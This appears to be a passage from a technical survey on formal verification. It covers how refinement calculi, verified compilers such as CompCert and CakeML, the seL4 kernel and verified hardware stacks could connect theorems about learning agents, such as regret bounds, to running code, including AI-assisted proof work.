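# Formal refinement from abstract agents to verified running code

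## What would it take to connect a proven agent to running code?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or piece of hardware behaves as a precise description requires. A proof covers every input the description allows, whereas testing tries only some. *QED at Large*, a survey of the field (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), traces the practice back to a pen-and-paper proof by Alan Turing in 1949 and the earliest supporting tools to 1972. Engineers have since verified a C compiler, an operating-system kernel and a good deal of cryptographic code.

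Theorists of learning and decision-making prove theorems about agents, for instance that a certain agent will eventually do almost as well as the best possible one. These agents are mathematical objects that may handle real numbers with infinitely many digits or search infinitely many options at once, which no computer can do. The guarantee applies to a program based on such a theorem only if the program behaves as the theorem's agent does, which also needs a proof.

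### Agents, policies and regret

An agent acts in rounds. In each round it chooses an action from a set $\mathcal{A}$ and receives an observation from a set $\mathcal{O}$, and the list of all actions and observations so far is its history. Formally, an agent is a function from histories to probability distributions over actions:

$$\pi : (\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{O})^{<T} \to \Delta\mathcal{A}$$

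Here $T$ is the number of rounds, the superscript $<T$ means that a history can have any length less than $T$, and $\Delta\mathcal{A}$ is the set of probability distributions over actions. The function $\pi$ is the agent's policy. The definition does not require it to be computable.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use this definition and prove a typical theorem with it. Their agent works in surroundings that it can only partly model. For each action, the model gives a set of probability distributions over observations, and an adversary may pick a different one from the set each time. Regret is the difference between the reward that the best policy could guarantee against such an adversary and the reward the agent gets. For a task with finitely many states, repeated over many episodes, they show that total regret grows no faster than the square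 root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. With four times as many episodes, the bound on total regret about doubles, so the bound on regret per episode about halves. They also state that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, which would make it impractical to run on a large problem, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm could achieve a similar bound.

Most of the theory uses a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a number $H$ of steps per episode. What happens next depends on the past only through the current state, so a policy $\pi$ here needs to look only at the state and the step. Its value is the total reward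 that it can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{i=h}^{H} r(s_i,a_i)\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big]$$

Write $V_h^{*}(s)$ for the highest value that any policy achieves. If a learner follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, and that episode starts in state $s_1^k$, then its regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \textstyle\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_1^{*}(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\big)$$

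or, as *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) puts it in words, the expected loss from following the learner's policy instead of the optimal one. For tasks that never end, theorists drop $H$ and multiply a reward $i$ steps ahead by $\gamma^i$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1, so that the infinite sum stays finite.

The running example is a small agent. In state $s$ it holds, for each action $a$, an estimate $\hat q(s,a)$ of the total reward it can expect if it takes $a$ now and acts well afterwards. It must pick an action with the highest estimate. With three actions and estimates of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, either of the last two will do. Many learning algorithms end in this operation. *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies* (2019), for example, concerns "greedy" learners, which plan a single step ahead using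 their current value estimates.

### Specifications, semantics and machine-checked proofs

A specification is a precise statement of what a program may do. In the running example, the program must return some action $a$ such that $\hat q(s,a)\ge \hat q(s,b)$ for every action $b$. The specification gives no method for finding $a$, and it lets the programmer choose how to break ties. This kind of freedom is called nondeterminism. It does not imply randomness, since a program that always returns the first of the tied actions satisfies the specification.

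Proving anything about a program also requires a semantics for its programming language, a mathematical account of what each construct does when it runs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) uses a semantics for Rust in which subtracting one unsigned 64-bit integer from another gives the exact difference, or fails if the difference would be negative.

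One of their examples is a function that receives a whole number $x$ below 6,658 and has to return the remainder of $x$ after division by 3,329, a prime that the encryption standard ML-KEM relies on. To avoid division, the code multiplies $x$ by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits of the product, multiplies what is left by 3,329 and subtracts that from $x$. For $x=5{,}000$, the number left after dropping the digits is 1, and the answer is $5{,}000-3{,}329=1{,}671$. Few readers would see at a glance that this method works for all 6,658 inputs, or that no step overflows. The specification is one line, which says that the result equals $x \bmod 3329$. The theorem connecting the code to the specification is that for every permitted $x$ the function finishes without failing and returns that value.

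Ho and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a proof assistant. People write proofs in this kind of software, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. Other proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. A proof that passes this check is called a machine-checked proof. AI agents wrote much of the proof work in this project, which covers 16,700 lines of Rust, but nobody has to trust the agents because Lean's kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. As a result, the work needed for verification is falling fast. An early component of ML-KEM took the team about six months to verify. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week, plus a few days of human review, to formalise, implement and verify an additional algorithm.

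The trusted base is everything that the kernel cannot check but that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. Ho and colleagues trust, among other things, the Rust compiler, the two tools that translate Rust into Lean, the Lean kernel, and their own transcription of the published standards. Every verified system has a trusted base, a point that *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) makes about its own results. Ringer and colleagues, following earlier work by Kumar, divide the trusted base into formal models of components such as the processor, components that have no formal model (often the linker or the operating system), and the tools that check the proofs.

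### The links of the chain

A full chain of proof, from a theorem about an agent to a machine acting in the world, would have eight links.

1. The theorem about the ideal agent. Someone has to prove the guarantee itself, such as a regret bound, for an agent defined as a mathematical function.
2. A computable algorithm. The ideal agent may maximise over infinitely many policies, so the proof must show that a finite procedure makes a choice the ideal agent could have made, or else gives up no more than a stated amount of reward.
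3. An algorithm using random bits. Some agents have to act with particular probabilities, and a computer has only a supply of bits to work from. The proof must show that the bits yield the distribution in the theorem, or one within a stated distance of it.
4. A program on machine numbers. Computers round. Two estimates that differ slightly on paper can come out equal or in the wrong order, and the proof must either rule that out or bound what it costs.
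5. Compiled code. The machine instructions may do only what the semantics of the source program allows. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has a theorem of this kind, which Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, summarise: if compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source.
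6. The operating system and the processor. The proof must show that the system leaves the program's memory alone and that the chip executes instructions as their definition requires. Even very thorough projects stop somewhere. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a page about a verified operating-system kernel, lists some 340 lines of ARM assembly that the proof takes to be correct.
7. The trained weights. When the estimates come from a neural network, they depend on a large file of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Someone must prove that this particular file has whatever property the theorem assumes, for instance that no estimate is off by more than a given amount.
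8. The physical or digital surroundings. Here the task is to show that the states, probabilities and rewards in the theorem fit the road, market or computer network in which the agent acts. Proof alone cannot do this, so measurement has to come in.

Several of the middle links are refinements, meaning that the more abstract description allows everything the more concrete one can do. Refinement makes it possible to combine separate proofs into one.

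Joining them also shrinks the trusted base, which is the main reason to want a chain of proofs rather than separate results. *Granite* (2026), a method for verifying processors, shows how this works. Its proof about a processor design rests on a contract of roughly 700 lines that defines what a fragment of the RISC-V instruction set does. On its own, the proof is only as trustworthy as that contract. But once it is joined to a proof about software that relies on the same contract, the contract drops out of the trusted base. The software proof assumes the contract and the hardware proof establishes it, so an oddity in its wording can no longer leave a gap between the two proofs.

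People have built long parts of such chains. *HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) takes a mathematical formula from a robot control system through seven levels of description down to LLVM IR, a low-level language that many compilers share. The upper levels compute with real numbers and the bottom two with 64-bit floating-point numbers. Moving from real to floating-point numbers required a numerical analysis specific to that application. HELIX covers link 4 and part of link 5 in the list above, and leaves the step from LLVM IR to machine code to other projects.

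*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) goes further down, to hardware. In five weeks, directing a handful of AI agents, Hickey took his 1990 theorem about switching networks through a Lean proof, a verified compiler and a small verified operating layer to a processor design that he sent for manufacture. The Lean kernel covers the path from specification to generated circuit descriptions, but below that point he had to rely on automated equivalence checkers outside Lean. Only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells in the design he originally submitted came from kernel-checked sources. AI agents wrote the hardware code for the other 614 directly. This is impressive for one person in five weeks, but it is also a reason to ask how much of any "verified stack" the proofs cover. Neither Hickey's chain nor HELIX begins with a theorem about an agent that learns.

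### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls an agent "proven" may mean that the mathematics is right, that the code matches the mathematics, or that the mathematics describes the world, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Published proofs about learning algorithms do contain errors. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, cites a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum indicates that one of its major results is entirely wrong. Zhang responded by proving in Lean that two classic learning algorithms converge. This settles the mathematics for those two, but it doesn't verify any program that people run. Zhang's Lean definition of the update step for one of them is marked `noncomputable` because it works on exact real numbers, so Lean can reason about the step but cannot execute it.

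*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments to check an agent's code against its mathematics. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making under which an agent maximises its expected reward in the worst case that its beliefs allow. The program scores each policy in a finite list by that worst case and picks the highest-scoring one, as in the running example but with policies in place of actions. When the agent had the same hypotheses and uniform prior as a standard Bayesian agent, and no worst case to guard against, the two agents' regret curves were exactly the same in four test environments, as the theory predicts. In Newcomb's problem, where the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice, it consistently found the optimal policy. These tests are sensible and would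 probably have exposed a gross programming error, but they cover only a few small cases. The paper does not prove that the best policy on the list is close to the best of all policies, or that the code computes the scores correctly on untested inputs.

A proof about a model does not show that the model describes the world. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) uses a theorem prover for systems that mix computation with physical motion to prove that a bouncing ball never rises above the height from which it fell. The proof still goes through if the file is renamed from `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx`, but renaming it does not make any car safer. The model is not quite accurate even for balls, since it assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces. When Platzer compares a real ball with conditions derived from the model, the ball violates them.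 He therefore distinguishes building the model right from building the right model. The agent that picks the highest estimate has the same problem. It can correctly compare 0.3 with 0.7 on verified hardware and still choose badly because the estimates came from a simulator in which the roads were always dry.

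## How does refinement carry a proof from a specification to a program?

Refinement lets a developer turn a specification into a program in small steps, each with its own proof. The intermediate stages mix specification and code, so the developer needs one way to define the meaning of both.

### Weakest preconditions

Edsger Dijkstra's weakest preconditions, from the 1970s, supply that meaning. For a program $S$ and a condition $R$ on its variables, $wp(S,R)$ describes exactly the starting states from which $S$ is certain to finish in a state where $R$ holds. Suppose $S$ subtracts 1 from a whole number $x$, and $R$ is $x\ge 0$. Then $wp(S,R)$ is $x-1\ge 0$, which simplifies to $x\ge 1$.

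Each construct of the programming language has a rule for calculating its weakest precondition. These are three of the rules that Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, in *Refinement*, set out:

$$\begin{aligned} wp(x:=e,\;R) &= R[e/x]\\ wp(S;T,\;R) &= wp(S,\,wp(T,R))\\ wp(S\sqcap T,\;R) &= wp(S,R)\wedge wp(T,R)\end{aligned}$$

For an assignment $x := e$, one replaces $x$ with $e$ throughout $R$. For a sequence, one works backwards from the end. The program $S\sqcap T$ may run either $S$ or $T$, and its user cannot choose which, so $R$ is certain only if both $S$ and $T$ guarantee it.

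### Specifications inside programs

In 1978 Ralph-Johan Back extended Dijkstra's language so that a specification could stand inside a program wherever code was still missing. Carroll Morgan and Joe Morris later built on his work independently of each other. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, write a specification as $w:[pre,\,post]$. It stands for any program that, started in a state where $pre$ holds, finishes in a state where $post$ holds and changes only the variables listed in $w$. If $pre$ does not hold at the start, the program may do anything, including run forever. When $post$ does not mention the starting values of variables, the rule is

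$$wp(w:[pre,post],\;R) \;=\; pre \wedge (\forall w \cdot post \Rightarrow R)$$

In words, the specification guarantees $R$ if $pre$ holds and every result that $post$ allows satisfies $R$.

The running example, an agent that must pick an action with the highest estimate, fits this form. Number the $n$ actions from 0 and keep their estimates in an array $q$. Write $Best(a,k)$ for "$0\le a<k$, and $q[b]\le q[a]$ for every $b$ from 0 to $k-1$", which makes $a$ a best action among the first $k$. The specification is

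$$a:[\,n>0,\;\; Best(a,n)\,]$$

Only $a$ is in the list of variables that may change, so a program cannot cheat by altering the estimates.

Specifications and programs now both have weakest preconditions, and one definition of refinement covers them all:

$$S \sqsubseteq T \quad\text{if and only if}\quad wp(S,R)\Rightarrow wp(T,R)\ \text{ for every } R$$

So $T$ refines $S$ if $T$ guarantees everything that $S$ guarantees, and possibly more. With estimates of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, the specification guarantees $q[a]\ge 0.5$ but not $a=1$, since it also allows $a=2$. A program that returns the first of the tied actions guarantees both.

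A refinement may also finish where the original might not. Morgan and colleagues describe a program that may halve $x$ if 2 divides it, may divide $x$ by 3 if 3 divides it, and has no guaranteed behaviour if neither does. They refine it to a program that halves even numbers and divides all others by 3, rounding down. For $x=6$, the original could produce 3 or 2, and the new program always produces 3. For $x=7$, the original had no guaranteed behaviour, and the new program produces 2.

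A proof can proceed in small steps because refinement is transitive: if $S\sqsubseteq T$ and $T\sqsubseteq U$, then $S\sqsubseteq U$. After a hundred correct steps, the last program still refines the original specification, without anyone having to compare the two directly. Refinement is also monotonic, so refining one fragment of a large program refines the whole program. Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, explains the practical benefit for teams, which is that a programmer can refine one part without ruining colleagues' work on the rest. Some language features break monotonicity. Cavalcanti and colleagues mention private attributes in object-oriented languages, because an improved class need not have the same private attributes as the class it replaces.

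### Deriving the agent's choice

The derivation below uses the laws in Morgan and colleagues' collection, most of which need only a line or two of checking. The plan is to go through the actions in order and remember the best one so far. This needs a counter $k$ and an invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop:

$$I \;=\; 1\le k\le n \;\wedge\; Best(a,k)$$

If $I$ holds and $k=n$, then $a$ is a best action overall. The developer can therefore add $k$ as a local variable and replace the original postcondition by this stronger one. The next step splits the task at the moment when $I$ first becomes true:

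$$\begin{aligned} a:[\,n>0,\;Best(a,n)\,] \;&\sqsubseteq\; a,k:[\,n>0,\;I\wedge k=n\,]\\ &\sqsubseteq\; a,k:[\,n>0,\;I\,]\;;\;\; a,k:[\,I,\;I\wedge k=n\,]\end{aligned}$$

The part before the semicolon becomes the assignment $a,k:=0,1$, because action 0 is the best when only the first action is considered. This step needs $n>0$, since with no actions there would be no action 0 to start from.

The part after the semicolon becomes a loop that runs as long as $k\ne n$:

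$$\mathbf{do}\;\; k\neq n \;\rightarrow\; a,k:[\,k\ne n\wedge I,\;\; I\wedge 0\le n-k<n-k_0\,]\;\;\mathbf{od}$$

Here $k_0$ is the value of $k$ at the start of the pass. Each pass must restore $I$ and make $n-k$ smaller without taking it below zero. Because $n-k$ is a whole number, it can shrink only finitely many times, so the loop must end, with $I$ true and $k=n$.

The law for introducing loops has no side conditions, so a developer can apply it with an unworkable invariant or shrinking quantity. Suppose the developer had asked for $k$ to shrink, instead of $n-k$. On a pass that starts with $k=1$, the body would have to make $k$ less than 1 while keeping it at least 1, which no code can do. Morgan and colleagues call a specification like this a miracle. It cannot lead to a wrong program, because no executable program refines it, but a developer who fails to notice it will waste time trying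 to implement it. By their test, a specification is feasible if, from every state satisfying $pre$, some final state satisfying $post$ can be reached by changing only the variables in $w$.

With the right choice, the body is easy. It ends with $k:=k+1$, and what remains to do before that is

$$a:[\,k<n\wedge I,\;\;Best(a,k+1)\,]$$

The program has a best action among the first $k$ and needs one among the first $k+1$. The only new candidate is action $k$, which gives

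$$\mathbf{if}\;\; q[a]\le q[k]\rightarrow a:=k\;\;\;[]\;\;\;q[k]\le q[a]\rightarrow \mathbf{skip}\;\;\mathbf{fi}$$

In Dijkstra's notation, the condition before each arrow is a guard, and the program may run any branch whose guard is true. The command **skip** does nothing. At least one guard is always true, since any two real numbers can be put in order. When the estimates are equal, both guards are true, and the program may switch to action $k$ or stay with $a$.

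Up to here the derivation has given away none of the original freedom. The loop can still return any best action, by switching to it when $k$ reaches it and then staying put. The last step uses up that freedom. It changes the guard on $a:=k$ from $q[a]\le q[k]$ to $q[a]<q[k]$, so that a tie leaves $a$ alone. This is a refinement because one guard is still always true and the program has lost an option without gaining one. By monotonicity, the change inside the loop refines the whole program:

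```
a := 0;  k := 1;
while k ≠ n do
    if q[k] > q[a] then a := k;
    k := k + 1
```

Given estimates of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, the program moves from action 0 to action 1, keeps action 1 when action 2 ties with it, and finishes with $a=1$. Tightening the other guard instead would have produced an equally correct program that returns the last of the tied actions.

The result is the first best action, but the derivation proves only that it is a best action. Proving that it is the first would require adding to both the invariant and the specification the condition that every estimate before position $a$ is strictly lower than $q[a]$.

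### Changing the data

In the example, the estimates were already in an array. A theorem about an agent is more likely to use a value function $V$, which assigns a number to every state in a finite set $\mathcal{S}$. To store it, a programmer numbers the states with a function $i$ and keeps the values in an array $t$. The laws used so far cannot relate a program that uses $V$ to one that uses $t$, because the two programs have different variables.

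Data refinement bridges the gap with an abstraction relation $J$, a condition that holds when an abstract state and a concrete state correspond. Here $J$ is "$V(s)=t[i(s)]$ for every state $s$". The starting array must correspond to some permitted starting function. After that, each abstract operation $P$ and its concrete replacement $P'$ must satisfy

$$(\exists V\cdot J\wedge wp(P,R))\;\Rightarrow\; wp(P',\;\exists V\cdot J\wedge R)$$

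for every condition $R$ that does not mention the array. For operations like the ones here, this means that if the two programs begin in corresponding states and $P$ is certain to finish, then whatever $P'$ does, $P$ could have done something that leaves the states corresponding again. This way of matching steps is a forward simulation.

Refinement replaces the operation that sets the value of state $s$ to $x$ with the assignment $t[i(s)]:=x$. Afterwards both versions give $x$ for state $s$. For any other state $u$, the function's value is unchanged, and so is the array entry, provided that $i(u)\ne i(s)$. The proof therefore requires the numbering to give every state its own index. If a wet road and a dry road shared an entry, an agent updating its value for one would overwrite its value for the other, and the proof would fail at this step.

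Morgan and colleagues prove that data refinement of the parts of a sequence, conditional or loop gives a data refinement of the whole. A programmer can therefore replace the operations one at a time and keep the algorithm's structure. The programmer can also calculate a concrete program from the abstract program and the abstraction relation, instead of guessing one and then proving it correct.

A good representation may also discard information. One of their examples is a small module that collects numbers and reports their mean, which is how some agents estimate the reward from an action. The abstract version keeps every number. The concrete version keeps only the sum and the count, and entering a number $r$ adds $r$ to the sum and 1 to the count. The collections {1, 5} and {3, 3} are then stored identically, which does no harm because both have a mean of 3. If the module also had to report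 the largest number, this representation would fail.

### Refinement in a proof assistant

Writing a long derivation by hand is laborious and error-prone, and someone still has to translate the finished program into a real programming language. Several researchers have therefore moved refinement into proof assistants.

Lammich (2013), in *Refinement for Monadic Programs*, built a framework of this kind in Isabelle after running into a problem with choices like the agent's. Isabelle mainly works with functions, and a function that picks an element from a set always picks the same one. If the abstract algorithm uses such a function, every implementation must pick that element too, even if another would be quicker to find. In Lammich's framework, a program instead denotes the set of all results it may return, or a special value for a failed assertion. The user proves the algorithm correct with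 abstract sets and open choices, then replaces the sets with efficient data structures and settles the choices, until Isabelle can generate executable code. One worked example refines breadth-first search, a method for finding shortest paths, to a program in the language ML. The seL4 project used a closely related construction to refine its specification of an operating-system kernel.

In *From proposition to program*, Swierstra and Alpuim embed Morgan's calculus in Rocq. They represent a specification as a precondition and a postcondition, define refinement directly on such pairs, and prove in Rocq that their definition agrees with the one based on weakest preconditions. Their first version could check a derivation only if the user already knew the final program and typed in every intermediate stage. They then restated the laws so that the user starts with the goal "there is an executable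 program that refines this specification" and builds the program by applying the laws one at a time. An early form of their assignment law could be applied to any specification, so users could postpone the proof work and end up with an unprovable goal. The final form requires users to justify each assignment when they introduce it.

Their rule for loops does not require the loop to end, a gap they acknowledge. Someone could replace the whole body of the agent's loop with **skip** and still prove the result correct, since a body that changes nothing preserves the invariant. With two or more actions, that program would never return an answer. The calculus in *A Mechanized Theory of Program Refinement* (Sall, Peschanski and Chailloux, 2019), which is also in Rocq, does require a proof of termination. It keeps every intermediate specification in the finished text, along with the proof of each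 step, so a later programmer can see why the code looks as it does.

### What survives refinement

When the specification's precondition holds, every run of a refined program is one that the specification allows. Any property of individual runs that the specification guarantees therefore holds for the program too. For example, if no permitted run writes to the network after reading a file, no run of the program does either. This applies only to properties that the specification can express. Morgan and colleagues leave out time and memory, so a valid refinement could still be too slow or use too much memory to be practical.

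Refinement may not preserve secrecy. Suppose the agent's computer also holds a secret bit about a customer, and the program breaks the tie between actions 1 and 2 by choosing 1 if the bit is 0 and 2 if it is 1. The program correctly refines the specification, since both actions are best, but it reveals the bit to anyone who sees the action. The free choice in the specification seemed to hide the bit, but refinement allows a program to make that choice depend on the bit. Computer scientists call this problem Jacob's refinement paradox.

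*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why refinement can fail to preserve security. Whether an output leaks a secret depends on what the output would have been with a different secret, so it can't be determined from a single run. The paper defines a hyperproperty as a property of a system's whole set of runs. Refinement removes runs from this set, so it is guaranteed to preserve exactly those hyperproperties that still hold after any runs are removed. One of these is observational determinism, which requires that if runs look the same at the start to a user without clearance, they continue to look the same. Refinement can break a limit on the mean response time over all runs, because removing the fast runs raises the mean.

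One remedy is to allow fewer refinements. Morgan distinguishes choices left to the implementer from choices that the running program makes hidden from an attacker. In each run, refinement may enlarge the set of values that the attacker must still consider possible for the secret, but not shrink it. A rule that forbade all refinements would also protect secrets, so Morgan (2006) tested whether an earlier version of the idea still allowed useful refinements by deriving the Dining Cryptographers protocol, which lets a group find out whether one of its members paid for dinner without finding out who. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, has since brought a solution to the paradox into an Isabelle framework for security engineering.

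Programs with several threads can leak secrets more subtly, through the timing of a choice. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) describes a program whose threads share a stack, a store that returns the most recent item first. Two threads each add a number, 0 or 1, and then remove one. A third thread adds a 2 and reads a secret bit. If every stack operation is indivisible, no scheduler can ensure that the first thread always removes a number equal to the secret. But a well-known concurrent stack, which is a correct refinement of the indivisible one, lets a scheduler pause both removals halfway, wait until the third thread reads the secret, and then choose which thread gets which number.

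Attiya and Enea therefore define a stronger kind of refinement, which requires that whatever a scheduler can bring about with the implementation, some scheduler can also bring about with the specification. They prove that this holds exactly when there is a forward simulation, the same step-by-step matching that data refinement uses. Their proof covers finite runs. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* shows that for infinite runs the simulation also needs a condition that guarantees progress.

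Performance theorems about agents raise the same issue, because expected reward and expected regret are averages over many runs. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of five cells with a reward at the right-hand end. It can step left (action 0) or right (action 1), and all its estimates start at zero. If it breaks ties by tossing a fair coin, it will eventually reach the reward with probability 1. The program derived above always takes the first of the tied actions, so it walks to the left-hand wall and stays there. It earns nothing, so its estimates remain zero and the tie never breaks. That program correctly refines "pick an action with the highest estimate", but the theorem about the coin-tossing agent does not hold for it.

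A performance theorem carries over to the implementation if its proof covers every way of resolving the nondeterminism, including tie-breaking rules that change from round to round in response to the agent's history. This is because the implementation uses one of the rules the proof covers. If the theorem holds only when a fair coin breaks ties, the specification has to include the coin, and the definition of refinement must handle probabilities as well as free choices.

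## How much of a software stack has been verified end to end?

The agent's derivation ended with a loop in mathematical notation, which no processor can run. Turning it into a running program requires a compiler and the system beneath it, which are links 5 and 6 in the chain of proof. Engineers have been verifying both since the 1980s.

### What a verified compiler's theorem says

CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues have developed since the mid-2000s, translates most of the C language into assembly code. Its theorem concerns behaviours. A behaviour is the sequence of visible events in a run, such as reading input or writing output, together with how the run ends. The run may finish, continue forever or go wrong, for example by reading past the end of an array. Write $B(P)$ for the set of behaviours that a program $P$ can have. If the compiler turns a source program $S$ into assembly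 code $C$ without reporting an error, and no behaviour of $S$ goes wrong, then

$$B(C)\subseteq B(S)$$

Compiler researchers call this semantic preservation, which is refinement applied to whole programs. If the agent's program prints the action it has chosen, the compiled version prints an action that the source could have printed. But if someone sets $n$ to 4 when the array holds three estimates, the source reads past the end of the array and the theorem no longer constrains what the compiled program does next. The theorem also allows the compiler to reject programs, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

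Proving this for a whole compiler in one go would be unmanageable. CompCert therefore takes the program through a series of intermediate languages, each somewhat closer to the machine and each with its own semantics. For each pass, the proof defines a relation between states of the program before the pass and states of the program after it. The relation might require, for instance, that the variable $k$ has the same value as register 5. The proof then shows that related states stay related:

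$$s\sim c\;\;\text{and}\;\;s\xrightarrow{\,e\,}s' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{there is a } c' \text{ with } c\xrightarrow{\,e\,}{}^{\!*}\,c' \;\text{ and }\; s'\sim c'$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are source states, $c$ and $c'$ are target states, $e$ is any visible event the step produces, and the star means that the target may take any number of steps. When the source executes $k:=k+1$, the target adds 1 to register 5, and the relation still holds.

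The target may take zero steps to match a source step, since an optimising pass may delete an assignment whose result is never used. If the proof allowed this without limit, a source program that loops silently forever would match a target program that has already stopped. The proof therefore requires a measure that decreases whenever the target takes no step and that cannot decrease forever, like the quantity $n-k$ that ensured the agent's loop would end.

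Compiler researchers call this a forward simulation. It matches each source step to target steps, the opposite direction from the forward simulation used for data refinement, which matched each concrete step to an abstract step. On its own, this shows that the target can do what the source does, but it doesn't rule out other behaviours. Leroy rules them out using the fact that assembly code is deterministic. Given the same inputs, it has only one behaviour, so if it can do what the source does, it can do nothing else. C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression. CompCert fixes these choices at the start, and the proof for that stage instead matches target steps to source steps.

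In 2009, Leroy reported that the CompCert compiler had taken 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years of work. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of those lines, the semantics of the languages 10%, and the correctness proof the remaining 76%.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, has a slightly weaker theorem than CompCert's. ML programs can keep creating data as if memory were unlimited, so the theorem allows the compiled program to behave as the source does up to some point and then stop with an out-of-memory error. But CakeML also has a theorem about the compiler's own machine code, whereas CompCert's users rely on an ordinary OCaml compiler to build the program they run. CakeML's developers define the compiler as a function in the proof assistant HOL4, translate that function into CakeML source code with a tool that proves each translation correct,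 and then run the compiler on its own source inside the logic.

### A kernel and its binary

The seL4 proof starts from an abstract specification that describes what each system call does and leaves many decisions open. Its scheduler, for example, may pick any thread that is ready to run. A second specification, generated from a Haskell prototype, fixes the data structures and the order in which threads take turns. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved refinement from the abstract specification to the second one, and from there to the C code. The proof also rules out crashes and infinite loops inside the kernel.

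The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including roughly 9 for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Excluding those, the proof took about five times as much work as the kernel.

That theorem ended at the C code, which the team compiled with GCC, a compiler that has no correctness proof. Switching to CompCert, which has one, would not necessarily have solved the problem. Its formal semantics for C might differ from the one in the seL4 proof, and then the two theorems could not be combined. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein published another solution, which checks GCC's output after compilation. Their tools convert the binary and the C semantics into graphs of simple operations, and automated solvers then try to prove, function by function, that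 the binary refines the C. This method, called translation validation, has to be run again for every new binary, and it requires trusting the solvers instead of the compiler.

Secrecy needed separate treatment because of the problem that Jacob's paradox illustrates. The seL4 team first removed from the abstract specification the open choices whose outcomes user programs could see, then proved that the kernel prevents one group of programs from learning another's secrets.

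### From application to hardware

In 1989 William Bevier, Warren Hunt, J Moore and William Young of Computational Logic, Inc. published what is now called the CLI stack. A verified compiler translated a small high-level language into an assembly language called Piton, and a second verified translator turned Piton into code for a microprocessor whose design the group had also verified. The group described each level as an interpreter, a function that takes a machine state and a number of steps and returns the resulting state. For each neighbouring pair, they proved that running the upper interpreter gives the same result as translating the state downwards, running the lower interpreter and translating the answer back. The proofs combine because each one's lower interpreter is the upper interpreter in the next.

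In 1993 Matthew Wilding verified a Piton program that plays Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing objects from piles. The program was written for a later version of this stack and is the closest thing to a proven agent in the early literature. Wilding proved that it chooses its moves correctly and within a bounded time. Together with the proofs about the Piton compiler and the processor, his proof connects the mathematics of Nim to the design of the chip.

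Andreas Lööw and colleagues connected CakeML to hardware in 2019. They designed a simple processor, Silver, and proved in HOL4 that its circuit description implements Silver's instruction set. CakeML's theorem for Silver uses the same definition of that instruction set, so the two proofs combine into one theorem relating the circuit's behaviour to what the source program should output. The programs they ran on Silver included the CakeML compiler. The trusted base still included the tool that turns the circuit description into a configuration of the chip.

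In 2021, Andres Erbsen and colleagues built a smaller system, a light bulb that people can switch on and off over a network. Its network driver, application, compiler and RISC-V processor are all verified in Rocq. The top theorem describes which sequences of inputs and outputs may appear at the edge of the processor, without mentioning any of those parts. The system must start up and then change the bulb only when a valid command arrives. A reader can check that statement without understanding C-like languages, compilers or even RISC-V because the internal interfaces, like Granite's contract, are not part of the trusted base.

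Their next system, in 2024, was a server that opens a garage door by changing one bit when it receives a message with the right cryptographic key. This time the theorem covered the machine code but not the processor. It also covered elliptic-curve cryptography and put a fixed limit on memory use, which rules out the early exits that CakeML's theorem allows.

All of these systems are small, and their builders chose or designed most of the parts so that the proofs would fit together. Until recently, anyone who wanted such a theorem for existing software had to rewrite the software or spend years on it, as the seL4 team did.

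### What AI-written proofs changed in 2026

Fuzz testing is a common way to find crashes by feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries, using small functions called entry points that pass a string of bytes to the library. Each test tries only some of the possible strings. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude set out to prove that no string causes a failure.

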